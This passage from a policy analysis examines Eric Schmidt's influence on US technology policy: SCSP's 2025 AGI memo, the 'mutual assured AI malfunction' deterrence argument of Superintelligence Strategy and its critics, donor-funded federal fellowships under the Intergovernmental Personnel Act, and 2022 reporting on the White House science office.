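SCSP's name is similar to the NSCAI's, but the new body is private. Congress didn't create it, so the open-meetings and public-records laws that EPIC used against the NSCAI don't apply. Outsiders who want to know which companies shaped a recommendation have to rely on what SCSP chooses to publish.

### The AGI memo of January 2025

SCSP's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* is a six-page paper in a series of memos to the president. SCSP also published the same text online as *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump’s Transition Team*. The online version's subject line refers to big ideas for making sure that "America Wins" the AGI competition with China.

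SCSP told the transition team in a memo to expect the next level of AGI in 2025. The memo takes its levels from a paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who counted the chatbots of 2023 as "emerging" AGI. The next level on their scale is a system at least as good as the median skilled adult at most mental tasks, and superintelligence is several levels above that.

The case for action rests on three comparisons with China:

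- **Technology.** The United States led. Private investment in AI was almost nine times China's in 2023, and American companies had built most of the leading models. But the Chinese start-up DeepSeek had just released V3, which reportedly beat OpenAI's GPT-4o.
- **National ambition.** China had at least two institutes in Beijing with the open aim of reaching AGI. The United States had no national AGI programme. The nearest thing was a $2 billion research campaign that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had announced in 2018.
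- **Infrastructure.** The United States was ahead in chips and had half of the world's largest data centres. China generated about twice as much electricity, 8,950 terawatt-hours against 4,439 in 2022, and had put more public money into chipmaking.

The argument for a national programme rests mostly on the comparison of ambition, which is the weakest of SCSP's comparisons. The two institutes do research, and neither resembles a wartime crash programme. SCSP describes one of them as devoted to "safe and controllable" AGI. The Chinese success that worried SCSP came from DeepSeek, a private company, which suggests that China was catching up much as the United States had got ahead, through private companies. Total electricity output is also a poor guide to how much is spare, and China's has to serve four times as many people. Data centres depend on how fast a country can add new supply, and on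 that point SCSP had a better case than its own numbers show.

#### Several Manhattan Projects at once

SCSP's main proposal was a set of parallel "moonshot" programmes to acquire AGI for national security. SCSP repeatedly used the Manhattan Project as the model. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had already called for a single programme of that type in November 2024. SCSP wanted more than one so that the country could try different technical approaches and the effort could continue if one failed.

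It proposed three structures to run them. A steering committee of scientists and technologists would start the programmes, reporting directly to the president for six months. It was modelled on the National Defense Research Committee of 1940, which started American work on radar and the atomic bomb. A small permanent team under the vice president would follow the related contests in energy, networks and computing. The third was a "Washington D.C. AGI System", a large computing cluster on a military installation in the region. A general would lead it and the president's AI czar would oversee it, an arrangement borrowed from Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 programme for Covid vaccines.

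The proposal calls for a military site because government agencies would have AGI close at hand, without depending on a company's data centre, and because the military could get permits and build quickly. The proposal addresses the Pentagon's shortage of large data centres for classified work.

SCSP thought several programmes would be affordable because AGI is "not a pure hardware game". That now looks mistaken, since a single one-gigawatt data centre costs about 25 times as much as DARPA's whole campaign, by Schmidt's own 2026 estimate. A government that wanted to build frontier models in several places at once would need far more money than SCSP had in mind in the memo. The phrase "acquiring AGI platforms and applications" could also mean that the government would mostly buy models from companies and adapt them for its own use, which would cost less. But the Manhattan Project would then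 be the wrong comparison, because the army didn't buy the atomic bomb from a supplier.

#### Paying for it

For the short term, SCSP asked for new funds to "completely support" the moonshots and pay for AI in all the civilian departments. For the long term, it wanted a national infrastructure bank that would offer cheap loans, guarantee other lenders' loans and buy shares in large AGI projects. The government already has lenders of this kind for exports and overseas development. A guarantee costs the Treasury nothing unless the borrower fails, so the same amount of money can support far more building through guarantees than through grants. But the public risks having to pay if demand for AI falls short.

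The memo calls the approach "conservative" and contains no budget for it. The NSCAI had been much more exact. A short memo for a transition team has less room for detail, but without a budget its readers couldn't have judged whether the plan was affordable.

#### Attack and defence

SCSP wanted the National Security Council to prepare options for the president to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" foreign AGI systems that an enemy had turned against the United States. Its examples were systems for making biological weapons, launching cyberattacks without human direction and spreading propaganda to Americans. It argued that the government had organised too late for cyberwarfare and should not repeat the mistake.

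SCSP's list of defensive measures is longer. It proposed extending the system that limits the spread of chemical, biological and radiological weapons to cover AGI. The government would apply strict export controls to source code, chip designs and training data, and would require AI developers to meet cybersecurity standards. It would also set rules to protect model weights, because anyone who steals them gets the model without paying to train it. SCSP briefly mentioned international cooperation through shared information, joint research and common standards, but did not name China as a partner.

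SCSP leaves some of the hardest questions to others. It said the country needed "a simple position" on openly released models, but didn't offer one. It also asked the government to clarify whether, and how far, it should take control of AGI development from private companies. The answer directly affects the moonshots, because the government can't easily run several Manhattan Projects without deciding whether OpenAI and Google are contractors, competitors or state-owned companies.

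### What SCSP has asked for since

Most of SCSP's later proposals have been about applying AI, especially in machines. In a February 2025 memo, SCSP (2025) asked for a "Made in America Robotics Initiative" that would draw private investment into several regional clusters of robot makers, and for a Pentagon programme office to speed up adoption. It mainly feared that the United States would come to depend on China for robots and their parts, as it already does for commercial drones. SCSP's Abigail Kukura told The Robot Report that the team had consulted companies, investors, academics and officials, and that the memo grew partly out of a robotics summit SCSP held in October 2024.

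In September 2025 SCSP made proposals for the armed forces in *Offset X Evolved*. Waterman (2025), in *Pentagon Needs a Digital Command as Part of New Approach*, summarised its two main requests as a Digital Command and a Digital Warfare Corps. SCSP argues that China and other possible enemies have more people and equipment, and that the United States can make up for this only with better sensors, AI and autonomous systems. A separate command would give those technologies a leader with a budget, and give specialists a career path. The usual objection to a new command is that it adds a headquarters and takes skilled people away from the units that need them.

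The robotics commission, which has a sister commission on quantum technology, followed in March 2026 and published ten preliminary findings in October. SCSP released *The Open Frontier: How America Wins the AI Diffusion Race* the same month. Diffusion means the spread of a technology through an economy or from one country to others. The title fits Schmidt's 2025 call to compete in adoption and open models.

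None of the ten reports on the October home page has AGI in its title. The change of emphasis is sensible because it moves SCSP away from model development, where private spending already far exceeds anything Congress would approve, and towards practical gaps that companies may not fill. SCSP is still interested in rivalry, however. Bajraktari introduced the robotics commission by saying that "Physical AI", meaning AI that controls machines, will decide "the next era of geopolitical and economic power". The NSCAI had made the same claim about AI in general.

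### *Superintelligence Strategy*

*Superintelligence Strategy* gives the full argument behind the warning from Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang that Nolan reported in March 2025. Its three parts cover deterrence between great powers, nonproliferation to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and criminals, and competitiveness.

#### Deterrence

The deterrence part introduces "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. The name plays on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. The reasoning goes like this:

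1. One country starts a project that could lead to superintelligence, most likely by having AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems.
2. Its rivals expect to lose either way. If the project succeeds, one government gains overwhelming power over them. If the developers lose control of the system, everyone is in danger.
3. The rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop the project before it finishes, and they have the means. They can spy on it, corrupt its training runs, attack the power supply of its data centres or, at the extreme, bomb them.
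4. The first country knows this, so it holds back from an open bid for dominance.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang present MAIM mainly as a description of the position the great powers are already in, whether or not they realise it. They argue that this is because data centres are so large and so easy to damage. To make the position more stable, they recommend that governments tell each other in advance which projects would provoke a response and how that response would escalate. They also suggest building large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Inspections could reassure rivals that a data centre is doing ordinary work.

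This is why they reject a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. The original stayed largely secret, but a modern one would need huge, visible buildings and thousands of staff. China would notice it and act to avoid permanent defeat. They also reject leaving developers alone, and they reject a worldwide halt because they consider it too hard to enforce.

#### Nonproliferation and competitiveness

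The nonproliferation part deals with people whom threats don't deter. A terrorist group has no data centres to lose, so the only protection is to keep it from getting a dangerous system. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to treat advanced AI chips somewhat like nuclear weapons material, with licences, records of each chip's location and action against smuggling. Chips could carry features that confirm their location or stop them from working for unauthorised users. Developers would protect their model weights from theft and build in safeguards against misuse, such as checking who is asking for help with dangerous biology. The United States and China could cooperate on this, since neither gains if terrorists can make a new virus.

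The competitiveness part is closest to SCSP's usual work. The three want the United States to make more of its own AI chips, because a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply. They also want it to buy drones in large numbers and secure the parts for them, bring AI into military command, make it easier for skilled foreigners to immigrate, and pass laws that settle who is responsible for what AI agents do. A country can do all of this without trying to be the first to build a superintelligence.

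### Would sabotage really deter anyone?

Critics have mostly attacked the comparison with nuclear weapons. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, a research institute with long experience of nuclear strategy, questioned it within days of the paper's release. Nuclear deterrence works by threatening revenge after an attack, so nobody has to act unless someone attacks. Under MAIM, a government has to strike first, based on what it believes a rival is about to achieve, which is closer to preventive war. The strike also has to succeed, and a rival can spread its computing over many sites, bury it or rebuild.

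Jason Ross Arnold raised a different problem in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). The approach of superintelligence may be harder to recognise than a missile launch. Spies can count chips and buildings, but a software breakthrough may leave no trace visible to satellites. A government could miss the real danger or attack a harmless project because it looked suspicious, and faster AI progress leaves less time to check.

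Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied later in 2025 in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. On observation, they argue that governments don't need certainty. AI companies have many employees, leak often and are poorly protected against foreign intelligence services, so a rival would probably learn of a serious attempt. They say the clearest line to watch for is when AI systems take over AI research. On stability, they argue that nuclear deterrence also worked with vague thresholds and imperfect information, and that critics should compare MAIM with the available alternatives, not with perfect safety.

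The reply is fairly good on observation, at least for now. It also reveals a tension in the plan, since the better the companies protect their secrets from thieves, the less a rival government can see and the more it has to guess. The reply is less convincing on whether sabotage works. Covert damage to a training run might delay it by a few weeks, while an air strike on another nuclear power's territory could start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent. There may be no option between the two that is both safe and strong enough to matter.

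MAIM is therefore more persuasive as a warning than as a system to rely on. To be stable, it needs clear thresholds and sabotage that reliably works. But the warning that a race for dominance is dangerous holds if even one nuclear-armed government believes it is about to lose for good.

### Where the two documents conflict

| Question | SCSP's memo, January 2025 | *Superintelligence Strategy*, March 2025 |
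|---|---|---|
| Should the government run a crash programme? | Yes, several at once | No, because rivals would sabotage it |
| What is the aim? | American dominance | To stop any state from seizing sole control |
| When might a state attack foreign AI? | When an enemy turns it against the United States | When a rival's project threatens to give it dominance |
| Where should the big data centres go? | One on a military base in the Washington region | Far from cities |
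| How should the US treat China? | Outcompete it and deny it technology | Deter it, compete with it and cooperate against terrorists |
| What about chips and model weights? | Export controls and stronger security | Chip tracking, export controls and stronger security |

SCSP and the later paper both treat advanced AI as something like a weapon of mass destruction, whose ingredients governments should keep from spreading. Both recommend tighter security at AI companies and more public support for the industry's foundations. Both also expect the United States to be able to damage foreign AI systems, although SCSP presents this as an American option and the later paper presents it as something every major power can do to the others.

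SCSP's memo and the later paper by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang conflict on the central question. SCSP promised that its plan could "secure dominance for the next century", which is exactly the ambition that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected a rival to sabotage. The disagreement could be narrower than it appears, because the memo is about AGI and the paper is about superintelligence. On that reading, a military cluster that runs capable models for the government is ordinary competition, and only a dash for something far beyond human ability would be reckless. But that reading is hard to reconcile with the memo's promise of dominance.

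Even if SCSP meant something more modest than a bid for dominance, Beijing would have had trouble telling the difference. A general running a guarded AGI cluster near the capital, with a direct line to the White House, would look like the start of such a bid whatever the models were for. The later paper proposes inspections and agreed limits to ease this kind of suspicion, but the memo includes neither.

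It is unclear how Schmidt reconciled the two. As chair, he may not have approved the memo himself. He may also have changed his mind over those two months, or accepted wording from his co-authors that he wouldn't have chosen alone. His later remarks, such as his June 2025 scenario of bombed data centres, are closer to the paper.

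## How can a private donor pay for staff inside the US government?

A donor can give money to a nonprofit that lends a person to a federal agency and keeps paying them, though the donor can't put anyone on the federal payroll. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) of 1970 allows these temporary loans, which are called IPA assignments. Congress passed the Act mainly to strengthen state and local government, but agencies soon began using it for other purposes. In its report *Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 3,996 agreements from fiscal years 1984 to 1988 and found that agencies mostly used them to bring in university staff.

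### How an assignment works

The Act fills sections 3371 to 3376 of title 5, the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees*. The detailed rules are in part 334 of the matching regulations, eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)*. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel office, explains both to agencies in OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*. An assignment into government goes like this:

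1. **The outside employer has to be eligible.** State, local and tribal governments, universities and federally funded research centres can take part. So can a nonprofit if one of its main functions is to provide advice, research, education or similar services to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. An ordinary company can't.
2. **An agency certifies the nonprofit.** It looks at the articles of incorporation, the bylaws, the tax authority's letter confirming nonprofit status and any other evidence of what the organisation does. The certification is permanent, and other agencies may rely on it.
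3. **The person must already work there.** The minimum is 90 days in a career position.
4. **The agency, the outside employer and the person make a written agreement.** It covers the goals, duties, supervision, pay and conflict-of-interest laws. The agency's head or a delegate approves the assignment, and OPM doesn't have to.
5. **The assignment lasts up to two years**, and the agency can extend it by two more. Either organisation can end it early. It ends automatically if the person stops working for the outside employer.

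The second step doesn't require the nonprofit to name its donors. The rules bar companies from lending staff, but not from giving money to a nonprofit that lends staff.

The person can join the agency by appointment or on detail. An appointee draws a federal salary, while someone on detail usually stays on the outside employer's payroll, so outside money can cover the salary only on a detail. The agency may repay the employer all, some or none of the cost. If the person fills an established federal post and earns less than its normal rate, the agency must make up the difference. Details appeal partly because outside pay can be higher than federal pay.

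The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) tells agencies that the organisation that benefits most should pay the larger share of the cost, unless it can't afford to. This guidance fits donor-paid posts badly, because it implies that a nonprofit paying the full cost is either the main beneficiary or paying for help that the agency needs but can't afford.

### Which conflict-of-interest rules apply?

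Under the U.S. Code, a person on detail is subject to most of the ethics laws that bind federal employees, including criminal bans on representing outsiders before the government and on taking part in matters that affect their own finances. Cusick (2006), then director of the Office of Government Ethics, reminded agencies in *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Summary* that the executive branch's whole code of ethical conduct also covers these people.

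Section 209, one of the criminal laws, bars outside pay for government work. But the Act expressly allows details that the agency doesn't pay for, which implies that the home employer can lawfully keep paying the person's normal salary. A donor who paid the person directly probably wouldn't have that protection.

Section 208, the rule on financial conflicts, matters more here. GAO's *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022) explains that it covers the person's own interests and those of certain others, including an outside employer. It doesn't automatically extend to the employer's donors. Someone on loan from a nonprofit must stay out of a decision that would directly affect the nonprofit's finances, but section 208 alone would not keep them out of one affecting a company that a donor owns, unless they also work for the donor. The broader ethics code also covers the appearance of bias, but officials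 can apply it to a donor only if they know who the donor is.

Disclosure is patchy too. A person on detail files a public financial report only if the post requires one and the service will last more than 60 days in a year. Others may have to file a confidential report, or may not have to file at all.

### From Schmidt Futures to an agency

Schmidt Futures was an LLC, so it could not sponsor an IPA assignment itself. Its chief innovation officer, Thomas Kalil, called the IPA programme "very underappreciated" in a 2019 podcast and noted that for-profit companies were ineligible, according to *Eric Schmidt’s Expanding Influence Apparatus*, an investigation by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group that is very critical of Schmidt.

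The money went instead to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a nonprofit founded in 1945. Its Day One Project develops science policy proposals, and in 2021 it set up a "Talent Hub" to place people in government. Schmidt Futures was a donor to the Day One Project and also led the effort to establish it, according to an article in the journal *Issues in Science and Technology* cited by Tech Transparency Project.

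To start a placement, agency officials could submit an opening through *People are Policy*, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) Talent Hub's page, and ask for a fully or partly funded "Impact Fellow". FAS then advertised the post, interviewed applicants and sent a shortlist to the agency, which chose the fellow. Fellows usually served for a year. The money came from a pool with more than 20 donors, according to FAS's *Impact Fellowship FAQ* (2023).

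In outline, Schmidt Futures gave money to FAS, FAS paid the fellow, and an agency supervised the work. FAS wrote in the same FAQ that its fellows were most often independent contractors and only occasionally full-time employees. Contractors got an extra $2,000 a month for health and living costs in place of benefits. It is hard to see how a contractor could meet the requirement of 90 days in a career position. Some may have entered government under other hiring powers, since FAS mentioned the Act only as one example. FAS and the agencies may also have read the rule loosely. The individual agreements would show which, but the agencies that hold them don't routinely publish them.

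The first fellow, John Whitmer, served at the Education Department's research institute, according to *I've always been around people who make a living by caring*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). FAS reported ten placements in 2021, and Tech Transparency Project later counted at least 24. The total had reached 50 by mid-2023, according to Impala's *Federation of American Scientists*, a profile based on FAS's tax return.

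Most of the known posts had little to do with AI. At least six fellows worked on clean energy at the Energy Department. One at the immigration service worked on AI, specifically on how immigration policy could help the country's security and economy, which is close to the NSCAI's argument for admitting more foreign scientists. Schmidt did not fund all 50 fellows. The Agriculture Department gave FAS the largest federal grant in its history to run a fellowship on food systems.

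### "He paid the salary" or "he gave under a third"?

A Schmidt Futures spokesperson said the company provided no more than 30% of the Day One Project's funds, according to InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups and their donors. Critics say that Schmidt paid the salaries of government staff, which could be true even if the spokesperson's figure is correct.

A hypothetical pool pays ten fellows $180,000 each, or $1.8 million in all. One donor gives 30% of it, or $540,000, which equals the cost of three fellows.

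| Hypothetical example | Gift to the general pool | Gift reserved for three fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Donor's total gift | $540,000 | $540,000 |
| Donor's share of the pool | 30% | 30% |
| Donor's share of each of the three salaries | $54,000 | $180,000 |
| Donor's share of each of the other seven | $54,000 | $0 |

With a general gift, the donor can fairly be said to have paid under a third of each salary, whereas a reserved gift paid three people's whole salaries and nothing towards the rest. The 30% figure is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show which arrangement existed. Even with a general gift, three posts might disappear if the donor left and nobody replaced the money.

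The main question is whether the donor could direct money to a particular person or post. Schmidt Futures denied this in its *Statement on Science Funding* (2022), saying that a neutral party ran the fund and that the company had "no control over specific appointments, policies or agencies". Some evidence suggests otherwise. Grassley (2023), a Republican senator, pointed out in a letter to the White House science office that one conference listed Whitmer as a "Schmidt Impact Fellow". Whitmer also advised Schmidt Futures, according to Tech Transparency Project. The fellowship title is weak evidence of an earmarked gift, but it would be an odd title for a fellow paid from money pooled by 20 donors. Press reports about the science office in 2022 raised the same question about other fellows.

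Another fellow, at the General Services Administration, appeared on Schmidt Futures' staff page while he worked in government. The 30% figure matters much less in his case, because if he was an employee of Schmidt Futures, section 208 covered its financial interests as well as those of FAS.

### What auditors found

In January 2022, GAO published an audit of the Defense Department, the Energy Department, NASA and the General Services Administration. People on IPA assignments made up less than 1% of the civilian workforce at each agency. In the parts of these agencies that could supply figures, 519 people started assignments in fiscal years 2016 through 2020.

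The auditors also read 53 agreements. The agencies usually repaid all or most of the salary, and in 25 cases they repaid the whole cost. GAO picked the agreements for variety, so the exact proportions may not hold elsewhere. The Energy Department aimed to have the outside employer cover just 15%. Taxpayers normally paid for the assignments in GAO's sample, although Schmidt Futures described assignments as "often at no cost to taxpayers". An FAS fellow paid entirely by donors was therefore an unusual assignee. Agencies in the audit mostly found people through existing contacts, without advertising, so FAS's open applications were fairer than the usual practice.

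GAO's most worrying finding was that nobody could say how many people were on assignment across the government, let alone who paid them. The Energy Department told GAO that 53 people had come in on assignment between fiscal 2016 and June 2019, while OPM's central database showed one. OPM didn't require agencies to report people on detail.

All four agencies told GAO that they checked assignees for financial conflicts in the same way as permanent staff. Earlier audits had found problems at other agencies. GAO noted that in 2017 the National Science Foundation's inspector general found that the foundation needed better controls on assignees' conflicts of interest. The foundation gives research grants to many of the universities that lend it staff, so assignees there could have such conflicts. In 2020 the Environmental Protection Agency's inspector general found that the agency couldn't accurately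 count its assignees.

None of these audits tested the FAS scheme. GAO's data ended in September 2020, and the first fellowship began in 2021.

### Internships and lists of candidates

Schmidt Futures also paid for junior staff. In 2021 it announced funding for 400 student interns at federal agencies through the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that tries to improve the civil service. One group was to work on contracting and purchasing. Schmidt Futures later announced a similar programme for the Commerce and Transportation departments. Interns have far less influence over policy than senior advisers, though some of them will stay in government.

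Other projects recommended people or hiring methods without paying anyone's government salary. Schmidt Futures produced a guide to recruiting technologists for the Pentagon. It also funded a Day One project on reforming the defence budget process, which was to supply lists of candidates for a new commission and its staff, according to Tech Transparency Project. The same investigation cites a Reuters report that Schmidt recommended people for Pentagon jobs to President Biden's transition team. Such recommendations could matter more than a fellowship, because commissioners and senior officials make decisions that a fellow can only advise on. But outsiders of every kind suggest names to a new administration, and the appointing officials can ignore them.

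### Should donors pay for public staff?

The argument in favour is partly about skills, as officials at all four agencies told GAO that assignments brought in technical experts they otherwise struggled to get, and did so faster than ordinary hiring. The Pentagon's DARPA used one to bring in a manager for AI programmes, and its officials credited a resulting project with major advances in voice recognition. Pay also makes recruitment difficult. DARPA exceeded its own salary limit in two of the 11 agreements GAO reviewed because it would otherwise have lost the candidates.

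This is good evidence for lending experts to government but weaker evidence for letting donors pay them, since an agency with the money can use the same Act and reimburse a university itself. The case for donors depends on agencies that lack the money. Schmidt Futures made that case for the White House science office, which it called "chronically underfunded", and said that pooled philanthropy had helped staff agencies for over 25 years. A useful expert who arrives this year helps such an office more than a budget request that Congress may refuse.

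Congress controls the size of government partly through the budget, and donor-paid staff can weaken that control. Donors also get some say over which staffing gaps are filled, even if they don't choose the individual fellows. A food inspectorate and an AI office may be equally short of staff, but a technology billionaire is more likely to care about the AI office. OPM also warns agencies against using assignments to get around limits on staff numbers. A tight budget isn't quite the same as a staffing limit, but donor-paid posts can get around it in much the same way.

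The Tech Transparency Project makes a harsher accusation, that Schmidt used the scheme to place "acolytes" who could advance his financial interests. Its evidence is mostly that fellows worked in fields where he had investments. That proves little about his intentions, because he invests in so many technologies that almost any technical post would overlap with one of them. The overlap is a better argument for checking each fellow's work against the donor's holdings. In its March 2022 statement, before this investigation appeared, Schmidt Futures had said that its staff had no authority to make policy decisions. But people who draft options and brief officials can affect decisions that others make.

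Fellows also have reasons to keep a funder happy. They may want an extension or a later job, and the post ends if the outside employer lets them go. The agency's power to choose and supervise fellows reduces this problem but does not remove it. Publishing each fellow's agency, duties and donors would help more and would take little effort. Grassley had to write to the science office to ask for a list of its assignees and their agreements. GAO thought OPM could simply ask agencies for their numbers regularly.

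### Have the rules changed?

The main rules were the same in June 2026 as when Schmidt Futures was funding fellows. The definitions in part 334, including the one for eligible nonprofits, last changed in 2012. Since GAO's audit, OPM has stopped telling agencies that people on assignment can supervise federal employees. Its guidance now allows them to lead projects and assign work, but not to rate, reward or discipline staff.

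OPM has refused to collect better data. It told GAO in 2022 that new reporting would burden agencies and might discourage them from using the programme. OPM still disagreed with the recommendation and planned no action in its *Appendix* on open audit recommendations for fiscal year 2026.

The use of such schemes has probably changed more than the law governing them. Agencies cut staff and restricted most hiring during 2025, according to GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026). That could make free outside experts more attractive, or leave fewer managers willing to take them on. It is hard to tell which has happened because there are no central records.

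FAS has widened its work beyond federal agencies. Its undated job advertisement, *AI/ML Engineering Director Fellow*, describes placements in state as well as federal government and offers a two-year term. In 2025 FAS and Georgetown University also launched fellowships for nine people with federal experience, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Georgetown Federal Alumni Fellows and Digital Service Alumni Fellows*, so some people were by then moving out of federal government. It is unclear whether any Schmidt money still pays for fellows in federal agencies.

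## What did the 2022 reporting on the White House science office show?

In March 2022 Politico reported that Schmidt's associates and money had an unusual presence in OSTP. A second report that December extended the story to fellows across the federal government. Alex Thompson wrote both, using internal emails and interviews with current and former staff. Almost everything else in print retells his articles, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm his findings. The exceptions are some official notices and letters, Schmidt Futures' own statement, and the Tech Transparency Project's searches through archived web pages.

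### Lander, Wallace and the first warnings

President Biden picked the geneticist Eric Lander to run OSTP, and Lander was sworn in on 2 June 2021. He came from the Broad Institute of Harvard and MIT, a biomedical research centre that he had directed and whose board Schmidt chaired. Winters (2022) describes this tie in *Playing Both Sides*, an analysis for EPIC, the privacy group that had sued the NSCAI. Schmidt and Lander had also both served on President Obama's council of science advisers, which Lander co-chaired.

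*Science Advisor Eric Lander Resigns in Disgrace* (Thomas, 2022) reports that Lander had taken leave from the Broad without giving up his post there. If he hoped to go back, he had a reason to stay on good terms with its board. Two other officials still worked part-time at the Broad while serving at OSTP.

Rachel Wallace, who was OSTP's general counsel and had worked for the federal government since the Clinton administration, later told Politico that she and others on the legal team had noticed "a large number of staff with financial connections to Schmidt Futures". They worried about the influence this gave the company, according to The Daily Beast's *Whistleblower Alleges Former Google CEO Has Unprecedented Sway Over White House*. Under Lander, the office had also tried to get Schmidt's organisation to pay some OSTP staff, which Wallace said raised significant ethical concerns, according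 to Becker's Hospital Review's *Ex-Google CEO helped shape Biden’s Science and Technology Office*. On this account, the office sought the funding rather than having staff pushed on it by a donor.

The lawyers acted on their concerns by urging one employee to withdraw from a fellowship that Schmidt Futures funded, according to Winters. An unpaid adviser from Schmidt Futures also left after ethics complaints. Internal checks therefore worked at least some of the time.

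Lander demoted Wallace to deputy counsel. She filed a complaint about his behaviour, and the White House began an investigation in the autumn of 2021. By December the investigators had found credible evidence that Lander bullied staff, in breach of the White House's respectful workplace policy. They did not find Wallace's demotion "procedurally improper", but they concluded that Lander had punished her in other ways, for example by shutting her out of meetings. As remedies, the whole office had to take training on the policy, and Lander had to hold more meetings with his subordinates.

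Someone then leaked a recording of a briefing on the investigation to Politico, and 14 current and former staff gave Thompson first-hand accounts. Politico published the story on the morning of 7 February 2022, and Lander resigned that evening. Biden split Lander's duties between Alondra Nelson, as acting director, and Francis Collins, as temporary science adviser, according to Scientific American's *Two Scientists Will Replace U.S. Science Adviser Eric Lander*. Dan Correa, chief executive of the nonprofit Federation of American Scientists, condemned bullying "from anyone" in the *FAS Statement on the Resignation of Dr. Eric Lander*.

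Lander resigned because of how he treated his staff, and the investigators' conclusions were only about that. People often conflate the bullying with the issue of Schmidt's money, and Wallace complained about both. House Science Committee Republicans later wrote, in a notice listed among their *Press Releases*, that a whistleblower was demoted "after she raised concerns" about Schmidt's funding.

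The events may have happened in that order without one causing the other. Lander fell out with many people who had nothing to do with ethics advice, and the investigators looked at the demotion and did not fault the procedure. However, Republicans on the House Oversight Committee (2022) had alleged on 3 March, before the first Schmidt story, that OSTP leaders retaliated against staff who went to the office's ethics attorneys. Punishing a lawyer for ethics advice would be much more serious than shouting at her, but no published document links Wallace's demotion to what she said about Schmidt.

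### What Politico reported in March 2022

Politico published "A Google billionaire's fingerprints are all over Biden's science office" on 28 March 2022. Its three factual claims rest on different evidence and differ considerably in importance.

#### More than a dozen associates

A House Republican web page, *Biden's Science Office Indirectly Funded by Big Tech Foundation* (2022), quotes Politico's report that more than a dozen officials in the 140-person office, roughly one in eleven, "have been associates of Schmidt's", including some current and former employees of his. Politico cited staff interviews and internal emails.

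The number is probably right. Thomas also put the staff at about 140, and Schmidt Futures did not dispute the count in its reply. But "associate" could mean a person on Schmidt's payroll or someone who once held a fellowship that he funded. Schmidt Futures supported many scientists and policy people, so a science office would have hired some of them by chance. People also moved in the other direction, as Thomas Kalil and his colleague Kumar Garg did when they joined Schmidt Futures after working at OSTP. The figure shows that Schmidt's network and the office overlapped heavily, but it is weak evidence that he had any control over the office.

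The Republican page goes further and wrongly describes some staff as "on Big Tech's payroll". Schmidt had given up his last role at Google two years earlier, and the money was his own.

#### Two salaries

The second claim was that Schmidt Futures had indirectly paid two OSTP employees. The accounts published at the time name only one of them, Marc Aidinoff, whose case is better documented.

In August 2021 Elaine Ho, then OSTP's deputy chief of staff for workforce, wrote an internal email about how to pay Marc Aidinoff. She wrote that the Energy Department had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source for Marc" and that he would join OSTP as a Day One fellow of FAS, which she had already contacted. Grassley quotes the email in his letter to OSTP. Aidinoff held the fellowship for six weeks, until he became acting chief of staff.

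By January 2022 Aidinoff had gone from acting chief of staff to chief of staff. The White House (2022) announced that he would coordinate the work of the director and OSTP's six divisions, on subjects from pandemic preparedness to algorithmic accountability. The post was powerful, but Schmidt's funding for Aidinoff had ended before he became even acting chief of staff. Headlines saying that Schmidt paid the chief of staff's salary were right that he had funded Aidinoff, but wrong about the job Aidinoff held at the time.

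The sum was small too. If Aidinoff earned $180,000 a year (a guess, since the accounts give no figure), six weeks cost about $21,000. If Schmidt Futures paid only 30% of that, its share was about $6,000. His work on domestic and economic policy for Biden from 2013 to 2015 is enough to explain his promotion without the fellowship. He did have one other tie to Schmidt, through his earlier work for the data company Civis Analytics. Winters lists Schmidt as a founder and board member of the company. Aidinoff had left the chief of staff's job by mid-November 2022, when the White House's *Office of Science and Technology Policy Announces New Chief of Staff* (2022) named Asad Ramzanali as his successor.

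The email matters more than the money because it casts doubt on Schmidt Futures' account. The organization maintained that it gave to a common pool and had no say over who got the jobs. But an official wrote that someone had secured Schmidt Futures as the funding source for Aidinoff, which fits a gift reserved for one person much better than a share in a pool.

Politico reported in December that White House officials sometimes treated FAS and Schmidt Futures as interchangeable, so Ho may have written "Schmidt Futures" when she meant a fund it contributed to. Even if she did mean Schmidt Futures, the government chose Aidinoff first and then looked for someone to pay him. Grassley found it unclear why the Energy Department was arranging money for a fellow at the White House. The department may have handled FAS fellowships before and known whom to ask, but nothing published confirms this.

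#### Kalil's four months

Kalil, the chief innovation officer of Schmidt Futures, worked for four months in 2021 as an unpaid consultant to OSTP while still on Schmidt's payroll. He left after ethics complaints, according to Telangana Today's *Ex-Google CEO funneled money into Biden’s science office, paid salaries* (2022), a summary of the Politico story.

Kalil's case got less attention than Aidinoff's but is more awkward for Schmidt. Schmidt Futures paid Kalil, one of its senior executives, while he advised the office. The money didn't go through FAS, so there was no pool with 20 donors and no third party choosing among applicants. In the arrangement's defense, Kalil knew OSTP well from his earlier service there, and the office had good reason to want his help and got it without paying him. The accounts leave out what he advised on during those four months. Schmidt had little to gain from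 advice on hiring methods or prizes for inventors, but a good deal more from comments on AI funding.

### How Schmidt Futures and the White House replied

Schmidt Futures responded on the day of the report. It wrote that the article "misrepresented our relationship with OSTP" and that the claim of undue influence was unsubstantiated. It defended private support for OSTP as a long tradition and cited the office's founding 1976 law, which urges the director to make full use of outside organisations' services and staff, with their consent. It denied any control over the fellowships and wrote that OSTP kept "full discretion" over its hiring and decisions. It also wrote that the article gave no example of a policy decision made by Schmidt Futures staff.

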